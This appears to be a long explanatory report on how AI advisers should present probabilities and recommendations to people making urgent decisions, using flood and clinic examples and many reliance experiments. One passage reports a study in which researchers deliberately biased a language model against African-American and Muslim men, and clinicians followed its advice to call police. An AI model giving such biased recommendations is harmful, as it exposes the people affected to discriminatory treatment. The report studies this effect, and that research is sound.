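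Out of 100 questions, this model would answer 75 correctly and 25 incorrectly. After the cut, it would give at most about 37 correct answers and two wrong ones, and no answer to the other 61 or so. An emergency office can't leave most of its questions unanswered, though that might be acceptable for a trivia game.

The same paper cites a 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, who measured how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Averaged across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this measure ranked a right answer as more certain than a wrong one 79% of the time. That is useful but far from perfect, and close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for internal probabilities.

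All these results concern questions whose answers someone already knows. A model that is well calibrated on history and chemistry could still be badly calibrated on whether a particular river will flood tonight.

### What do the guessing rates measure?

People could easily mistake the "hallucination rate" published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis for a measure of calibration. The firm's AA-Omniscience test asks models factual questions about subjects such as law, health and engineering, and lets them decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer.

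Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Astra ran at its maximum effort setting and Argon at its high setting, so the comparison isn't entirely like for like, but a difference this large suggests the two models behave very differently when they don't know the answer.

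A model's hallucination rate doesn't show whether its stated percentages are right. If a model answered 100 questions, gave each answer a 60% chance of being correct, and got 60 right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never declined to answer. If a second model answered only 20 of the questions, claimed to be 99% sure each time, and got 18 right, its hallucination rate would be about 2%, or 2 wrong answers out of the 82 questions it didn't answer correctly. But its stated percentages would be too high, because only 90% of its answers were right.

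A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score on the test, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. If the score still works that way, Fable gets about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer. Its hallucination rate would then be roughly 57%, close to Astra's, even though only about 13% of the answers it attempts are wrong. A model that knows little can still achieve a low rate by declining most of the questions it would get wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

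The same scoring rule rewards some guessing. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than zero whenever p is above 50%. So to get the best average score, a model should answer even when it has a 51% chance of being right, although 49% of such answers will be wrong.

Comparisons over time also need care. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 51% to 59% doesn't show that the newer Astra guesses more.

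Declining to answer is sensible when a model lacks the fact someone asks for, but less sensible when the question is about the chance of a flood. The officer needs the 30% estimate before the flood arrives, and an adviser that answered only when it was certain couldn't provide it.

### Does it help to show how confident the AI is?

In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people trusted an AI's predictions more when it displayed confidence above 80% and less when it displayed confidence below 60%. Later experiments have tested whether adjusting trust this way leads people to the right answer, and the results depend heavily on the task.

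In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled with the AI's confidence (high, medium or low) and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice, which was right half the time. In a pilot study, people working alone were right only about a quarter of the time.

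People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice that was labelled high-confidence when right and low-confidence when wrong, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. High confidence also made people more likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice. The researchers' measure of this tendency was 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice. Low confidence, however, led people to reject a lot of good advice.

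Fregosi and colleagues compared confidence labels that matched the answer's accuracy (high when it was right, low when it was wrong) with labels that did the reverse. They call these calibrated and miscalibrated confidence, but a single answer can't be either. If "low confidence" means a 30% chance of being right, a perfectly calibrated adviser will be right on three of every ten answers it labels that way, and the researchers would count those three as miscalibrated. No real system can put the right label on every answer, so improving its calibration wouldn't necessarily bring a 20-point gain. The two kinds of label also came with different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard.

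*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with written explanations. One experiment used visual puzzles in which people worked out a missing picture. Another used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which require following a written argument. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six questions out of ten.

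| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | about 57% |
| Visual puzzles: AI's probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

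On the visual puzzles, the probabilities seemed to help people catch more of the AI's mistakes, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The probabilities and the explanations also came from different AI systems. On the LSAT questions, explanations clearly worked best, and people who saw them did better than the AI would have alone. Showing probabilities helped no more than showing only the answer.

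A likely reason is that people can check an explanation of an LSAT question by rereading the question and seeing whether the explanation follows from it. A fluent description of a visual pattern is harder to check. In a separate experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues revealed the AI's answer to each visual puzzle first and its explanation afterwards. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence in their own answers hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose when they saw the explanation, although the explanation had not made them more accurate.

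The duty officer's case has elements of both. The officer can check the statement "The upstream gauge has risen 40 cm in an hour", but "Conditions resemble those of previous floods" gives the officer nothing to look up and may be just as reassuring to read.

People solving the visual puzzles also left some of the information in the probabilities unused. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a simple rule would have achieved 69.5% accuracy, compared with the 60.5% that people achieved. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its most probable option was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The researchers worked this out after the experiment, so the rule might do less well on new puzzles.

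Explanations can also increase trust without giving people any better reason for it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

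Accuracy was about the same in all the groups, although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to lower it. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. There were also signs that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The measured delay doesn't include the time the explanation took to appear.

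These experiments all tested machine advice, but on students and other members of the public rather than emergency staff. No participants faced a tight deadline or had to judge whether a small chance was high enough to act on.

### Should the confidence come as a word or a number?

Fregosi and colleagues used labels instead of percentages because people disagree about what percentages mean. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. But this is a disagreement about the word "high", not about what 75% means.

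Like "unlikely" in a flood forecast, these labels and the phrases Steyvers and colleagues used don't show whether the chance is above or below a threshold. Both studies show that people respond to a model's words, but neither compared words with percentages directly, so they don't show that words work better than numbers.

Language models also have to interpret such words, for example when an office asks one to combine a forecaster's bulletin with gauge readings. If the bulletin calls a flood "unlikely", the model might read that as 15% or 35% and use the number in an estimate that looks calculated. People interpret these words differently even with an official lexicon in front of them, so there is little reason to assume that a model's interpretation will match the forecaster's. An office can test this on its own past bulletins, or avoid the problem by giving the model the forecaster's number.

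### Why might a calibrated figure still not help?

Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes did better when an AI appeared more confident than it really was. This makes sense if people give the AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose an event has even odds beforehand, the AI's evidence supports 70%, and people count only half of that evidence. If the AI displays 84%, they will end up at 70%. But anyone who takes the 84% at face value will be misled, and people who discover the exaggeration may stop believing the system altogether.

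A person usually has some information that the AI lacks, and combines it with the AI's figure. A sensible person will be more inclined to act when the AI's figure is higher or their own impression is more alarming. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that in some situations nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated.

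For example, suppose the flood model gives a 20% chance of flooding on each of 100 nights, and the trailer park floods on 20 of them. On 50 of those 100 nights, it is pouring at the park and the officer is worried. On the other 50, the sky is clear and the officer is calm, but heavy rain upstream is filling the river. The park floods on four of the nights when the officer is worried and 16 of the nights when the officer is calm.

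The model's 20% is correct on average, but the real chance of a flood is 8% when the officer is worried and 32% when the officer is calm. With a 10% threshold, the officer should evacuate only on the calm nights. At the earlier costs of 10 for an evacuation and 100 for an unprotected flood, that policy costs 900 over the 100 nights. Evacuating only on the worried nights, as most people would be tempted to do, costs 2,100. Evacuating every night, regardless of the weather outside, costs 1,000, less than half as much.

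Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for "human-alignment" between the AI's confidence and the person's. If both the AI and the person rate a flood as more likely on one group of nights than on another, floods should be at least as common in the first group. When this holds, a person can follow their instincts about both sources and still make the best decisions.

One way to achieve it is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the system would show 8% when the officer is worried and 32% when the officer is calm. But the system would have to ask for the officer's impression before giving a figure, which takes time. It would also need enough past cases to learn how the officer's impressions relate to floods.

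Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with a card game and 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked a card at random from a pile of 65. Players saw 21 cards from the pile and guessed whether the picked card was red or black. They then saw the AI's probability that it was red and could change their guess. They earned 12 pence for each correct guess and lost 12 pence for each wrong one.

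The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated in three of the groups. The researchers changed only which cards the players saw, so that in one group the cards tended to hide the AI's mistakes. For example, the AI might put the chance of red just below 50% and most of the visible cards might be black, even though the pile was mostly red. The largest violation of human-alignment in that group was 20 percentage points, compared with 6 and 10 points in the other two.

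Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess. The groups had also seen different cards, which weakens this as evidence for human-alignment. If the cards and the AI both point to black, a player cannot know that red is the better bet, however well they use the AI's figure.

A fourth group provides a fairer test because its players saw cards selected in the same way as those in the badly aligned group, but with AI probabilities that the researchers had recalibrated using other players' confidence. Recalibration reduced the largest violation from 20 points to 12, and players made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence was strong for players whose first guess had been right and weak for those whose first guess had been wrong. Adjusting an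 AI's probabilities to suit its users therefore seems to help, but so far only a little.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how much value a learner can expect to lose while learning, with and without alignment. Suppose an officer has four levels of worry and the AI can show any of 100 percentages. The officer may have to learn the right action for each of the 400 combinations without alignment, but only four thresholds with perfect alignment, one for each level of worry, because evacuating is the right action whenever the AI's figure is above the threshold.

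With H levels of human confidence, B possible AI figures and T decisions, the expected loss without alignment grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T) in the hardest cases. With perfect alignment, an algorithm can keep the loss to about √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of possible AI figures. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran their algorithms on data from two experiments with people and found that assuming alignment could still reduce the loss when alignment was only approximate.

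However, the learners were algorithms, and the proofs assume that the learner sees the outcome of every decision. The officer can look at the levee the next morning, but serious floods are too rare for anyone to learn even four thresholds from them.

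## How should an AI adviser report a probability in an emergency?

An AI adviser should probably give one rounded number, name the event and time window, and say whether the number is above the user's action threshold. It should also say when new information could change the number. Researchers have tested some of these practices separately, but none of the studies tested the whole message on professionals with only minutes to decide. Whether the adviser should also recommend an action is more disputed.

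### Four messages about the same flood

Suppose that at 4:00 a.m. a well-calibrated AI estimates a 25.3% chance that a river will flood a clinic by 6:00. Protecting the clinic costs 10 and an unprotected flood costs 100, so the action threshold is 10%. Doing nothing costs about 25 on average, so protecting the clinic is clearly better. The AI could send the night manager any of four messages.

Protection is worth its cost at any probability above 10%, so a report of "25.3%" is enough for a manager who remembers that threshold and compares the two numbers. The decimal place doesn't affect the decision.

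"Unlikely" is correct under NATO's lexicon, which defines it as a chance of 10% to 40%. But the word suggests doing nothing, which costs 15 more on average than protecting the clinic. Every chance in that range is at or above the clinic's threshold, so a manager who knew the lexicon would have to treat "unlikely" as a signal to act.

"About 25%" removes the false precision, but a manager who hears 25% as "probably not" may still do nothing.

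"About 25%, above your 10% threshold" makes the comparison for the manager and takes about a second longer to read. It looks like the best of the four, but the closest evidence suggests its benefit may be limited. LeClerc's students usually overruled a computer's correct advice to salt the roads when the percentage beside it was only just above the threshold. People might pay more attention to a threshold they had chosen themselves, but LeClerc didn't test that.

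### What is the next reading worth?

Even the fourth message can mislead the manager, because the 10% threshold is for choosing between protecting the clinic now and never protecting it, and the manager may also be able to wait.

Suppose a gauge reading at 4:20 will move the estimate to either 5% or 45%, with equal probability. The manager would then protect the clinic only at 45%. As in the trailer-park example, the average loss is 7.5 if the manager waits and 10 if the manager acts now, so waiting is better only if the delay adds a loss of less than 2.5. The table shows how easily that advantage disappears.

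| Situation at 4:20 | Average cost of acting at 4:00 | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate moves to 5% or 45% | 10 | 7.5 |
| The estimate moves to 20% or 30% | 10 | 10 |
| The estimate moves to 5% or 45%, but protection now costs 15 | 10 | 10 |
| The estimate moves to 5% or 45%, but it is too late to protect the clinic | 10 | 25 |

"About 25%" is the right estimate at 4:00 in all four situations, so the manager can't tell from the number whether to wait. The adviser needs to add how much and how soon the estimate may change, which Friedman and Zeckhauser call its responsiveness. The manager also needs to know how long protection will remain possible. If there is more than one chance in seven that protection will no longer be possible by 4:20, acting at 4:00 is better.

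A full message might read: "About 25% chance of water in the clinic by 6:00, above your 10% threshold. The 4:20 gauge reading should move this to about 5% or 45%. Start barriers by 4:40 at the latest." At four words a second, that takes eight or nine seconds to read.

The argument for including the second sentence is arithmetic, because Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey didn't test whether such information improves decisions. Developers can check that sentence against past records by comparing how far the AI expected its estimates to move with how far they moved. The third sentence includes a deadline because people may otherwise wait too long.

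### Which practices are worth the time?

The table covers the main proposals for reporting a probability. The times for extra wording assume the same reading speed. The times for asking first and for pausing come from experiments described below.

| Practice | Extra time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name the event and time window | 2 seconds | Partly tested: a time reference helped with some aftershock forecasts |
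| Put a word beside the number | Under 1 second | Tested: the word added nothing for intelligence reports and did harm in medicine leaflets |
| Round the number | None | Inferred from the accuracy lost by rounding political forecasts |
| Add a range | 1 second | Tested for its effect on trust, but not with a deadline |
| Compare the number with an agreed threshold | 1 second | Inferred from the costs; this wording is untested |
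| State how far and how soon the estimate may move | 3 seconds | Inferred from the value of waiting |
| Add a recommendation | 1 second | Tested on students and, with limited time, on trauma staff |
| Ask for the user's view first | 14 seconds | Tested on the public with a countdown |
| Make the user pause | 10 seconds | Tested on the public without a deadline |
| Train people with feedback | None during the emergency | Tested on students in a game |

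Naming the event justifies a two-second delay, even without better evidence, because a manager who thinks "25%" refers to the whole town will make the wrong comparison. Adding a word such as "unlikely" does not justify even a one-second delay.

Rounding needs care near the threshold. If the estimate is 9.6%, "about 10%, below your 10% threshold" looks like a mistake. "About 10%, roughly at your threshold" is better, and it also makes clear that the decision is close, since protecting costs 10 and doing nothing costs 9.6 on average.

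If the manager can wait, telling them that the estimate will change to either 5% or 45% at 4:20 is more useful than giving a range such as 15–35%, because they then know what they will learn and when.

### Should the AI recommend an action?

A probability alone can't determine what to do, which is the argument against having an AI adviser recommend an action. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, points out that any system that recommends an action has to assume some value judgements. A system that only describes the situation leaves more of those judgements to people, but its design can still favour some goals over others. For example, an AI that reports the chance of a flood but never the chance of a needless evacuation draws attention to the mistake of staying when people should have left.

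An AI adviser might recommend an action along with the probability because people in a hurry may understand a number and still not know what to do about it. *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support* (Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues, 2023) advises weather forecasters to accompany probabilities with the likely impacts and advice on prevention. This recommendation comes from a review of research in graphic design and social science, not from an experiment.

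Bolton and Katok tested both approaches in their paid game, where the possible loss was 100. All 240 students knew that the chance of a loss would average 50%. Some also saw the exact chance in each round, a recommendation based on it, or both. The table shows how often they bought protection when it was the better choice.

| What students saw in each round | Protection cost 75 | Protection cost 25 |
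|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 22% | 70% |
| A recommendation | 62% | 87% |
| The probability | 88% | 78% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

When protection cost 75, going without it was the sensible default, and giving students the probability was much more effective than a recommendation at persuading them to buy it. A recommendation was more effective when protection cost 25, where the sensible default was to buy it and students had to be persuaded to go without. Giving both came close to the better result at each price.

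Giving the clinic's manager both a number and a recommendation is the safer choice. The clinic usually does nothing, which seems to favour giving the number. But students who had to pay 75 needed protection only when the chance of a loss was at least 75%, which sounds alarming even without advice. A 25% chance doesn't sound alarming, so the manager may need the recommendation more than those students did.

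Explaining how the AI reached its recommendation doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute for giving the probability. In a second study with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some that the advice was based on comparing the cost of protection with the average loss. They found little evidence that this explanation worked as well as showing the probability.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff to decide, in limited time, whether injured children in 12 written cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The staff saw either no AI output, a summary of the important information, or a summary followed by a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and made some of its recommendations wrong.

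Staff made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no help, and took no longer. The summary alone was not significantly better than no help, nor significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that a display that includes a recommendation can help, but not that the recommendation caused the improvement.

Staff were sharply divided over the recommendations. Some liked using them to check their decisions, while others thought they lacked nuance or could bias people. The recommendations came at the end of each case, when many staff had already reached a first decision. A real emergency has no equivalent point, so designers must choose between advising early with less information and advising late.

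Before the experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians, most of whom wanted the system to show the patient's probability of receiving each treatment. This differs from the probability that the patient needs the treatment, because even a perfectly calibrated model will predict too many transfusions if doctors give too many.

Bad advice can also be more dangerous when it is given as a recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls about men in mental health crises. Participants had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. Some got advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased against African-American and Muslim men.

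When the biased model recommended an action, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about one and a half times as high for African-American men as for white men. The ratio was about the same for Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary did not mention. The researchers found no such bias when clinicians had no AI advice or when the same model only flagged a "risk of violence".

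But flags may have done less harm mainly because people took less notice of them. With an unbiased model, a recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that non-experts would do so, while a flag had no clear effect on them, though clinicians followed flags to some extent. Replacing recommendations with flags therefore protects people from a bad model but may make a good one less useful. The flags gave no percentages, and participants had no stated deadline.

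The AI and the person could also divide the work in other ways. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for helping people weigh their own hypotheses instead of explaining only the machine's choice. For the clinic, this could mean listing the evidence for and against a flood, which would take longer to read. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment that presents doctors with a "Recommended Treatment", "Options to Consider" or "Options to Avoid". An adviser to the clinic could rule out waiting past 4:40 and leave the rest of the decision to the manager.

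For a decision as simple as the clinic's, the adviser can give the probability and add "by your threshold, protect now unless you can safely wait for the 4:20 reading". The recommendation then depends on the clinic's own judgement of how bad a flood would be. This seems the best compromise, although none of these studies tested it.

### Who should set the threshold?

The clinic should set its own threshold before the flood season, because the AI's developers don't know how much expense and harm protection would cause there. A second clinic might have patients on ventilators whom staff can't move safely. If moving them would be 40% as bad as leaving them in place during a flood, that clinic's threshold is 40%, and the same 25% forecast is a reason to leave them where they are.

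It is probably better to ask managers what protection costs and how much of the loss it would prevent, and then calculate the threshold from their answers, than to ask them to name a percentage. The German emergency managers and the road-salting students described earlier often named high percentages, so asking for one directly may not produce a good threshold.

A threshold can also be out of date by the time someone needs it. If half the clinic's staff are away and protection costs 30 tonight, the threshold rises to 30%, and telling the manager that a 25% risk is "above your 10% threshold" would lead to the wrong action. This is a good reason to show the probability as well as the comparison, because a manager who sees only "protect now" can't take the missing staff into account.

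Public authorities must also consider the effect of false alarms, so a county may choose a higher threshold for sounding sirens than the clinic chooses for its own barriers. The AI can use the same estimate for both.

### Should people give their own view first?

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested cognitive forcing techniques, which make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, often by asking them to decide for themselves first. The techniques reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but they mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

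Forcing techniques don't always reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three of these techniques failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Swaroop and colleagues used the puzzles about sick aliens described earlier to test the effect of having people answer before seeing the AI's advice. With timers on the screen, people who saw the advice immediately took 41 seconds per puzzle, and those who answered first took 55. Answering first reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong or second-best answers from 59% to 44%, but average scores were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.76 out of 1.

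Whether those 14 seconds are worthwhile depends on how many decisions are waiting. In 20 minutes, someone who takes 41 seconds per puzzle can finish about 29 and score 22 points, while someone who takes 55 can finish about 22 and score 17. An office with thirty flood warnings to handle should probably show the AI's figure immediately, but a manager with one clinic has time for the extra 14 seconds.

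An adviser could also ask for a person's own answer before showing its advice, but only if that person tends to copy its mistakes. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often copied the AI's mistakes early in the session kept doing so later. On hard timed puzzles, these people scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. Answering first did not clearly help other people. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, so it needs a new test.

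Asking first can be a bad idea when the person needs the AI's help to understand the situation. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write a reasoned decision. People given ten minutes did better if they had a chatbot from the start, while those given thirty minutes did better if they started without it.

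The flood forecast requires much less reading than that, but a manager who has just woken up may know nothing about the river. One compromise is to ask "Are you worried about flooding? Yes or no" and show the probability after a few seconds even if the manager doesn't answer. The answer would also help an adviser that adjusts its probabilities to the user's own impression. None of these studies tested such a short question in an emergency.

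### Does slowing people down help?

More time can help people reject bad advice, but *Deciding Fast and Slow* found in its larger experiment that a few extra seconds helped very little. A newer approach slows people down only when they seem to trust the AI too much.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people solve 30 problems with an AI that displayed its confidence as a percentage. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Participants answered each problem, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

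Among AI diagnoses that conflicted with their own, the doctors accepted 26% of the wrong ones when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the correct ones when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. This happened even though the AI's stated confidence was well calibrated.

In one experiment, members of the public whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making a final choice. The pause reduced their over-reliance and improved their decisions. When trust was below 5, showing a ten-second "thinking" message before the AI's answer did not help. In an emergency, such a message would waste ten seconds and deceive the user.

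People can interpret a delay before an answer in opposite ways. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that a delay could make a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful, but that some people who waited 20 seconds began to doubt the system. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people judged algorithms' slow predictions less accurate and relied on them less. An emergency adviser should therefore show its estimate as soon as it is ready. If a pause is useful at all, it should come after the manager has seen the estimate.

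Srinivasan and Thomason also tried matching the explanation to the user's trust in the AI, giving people with low trust reasons why it might be right and people with high trust reasons why it might be wrong. With a real language model, this raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% on questions where trust was very low or very high and the user and the AI had first disagreed. In the experiments that tested supporting explanations, people had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, which may have contributed to the benefit.

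This method would be hard to use during a flood. The participants rated their trust after every problem, and the researchers could not reliably infer trust from how people had used the AI. The manager would have to rate the AI at 4:00 a.m., probably without having seen enough floods to judge it. High trust may also be justified if the AI has a good record.

Another proposal is for the AI to give advice only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* found that people responded more strongly to advice they received only some of the time, though the way the researchers introduced the AI may have contributed. That extra influence can do harm. Swaroop and colleagues' participants, when not under time pressure, copied more bad advice if they received advice on only some of the puzzles. If a flood adviser stays silent, the manager also can't tell whether the risk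 is low or the system has failed. A routine "3%, below your threshold" takes about a second to read and removes that doubt.

### Can people learn before the emergency?

Training can improve decisions without taking time during the flood. Students in Bolton and Katok's game, which took about 45 minutes, saw after each round whether the loss had occurred. With practice, they got better at keeping to their usual choice when it was right. They did not get significantly better at abandoning it when they should, apparently because false alarms cancelled out much of what they learned.

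The clinic's manager has to learn to abandon the usual choice, but feedback about the weather alone could reinforce it, because most 25% forecasts aren't followed by a flood. A drill should show what protecting or waiting would have cost over many similar nights, as well as what happened on one of them. It could also include nights when waiting for a gauge reading is sensible and nights when waiting leaves too little time to put up the barriers. The studies here didn't test whether such a drill would still help months later, when the manager has to decide at 4:00 a.m.
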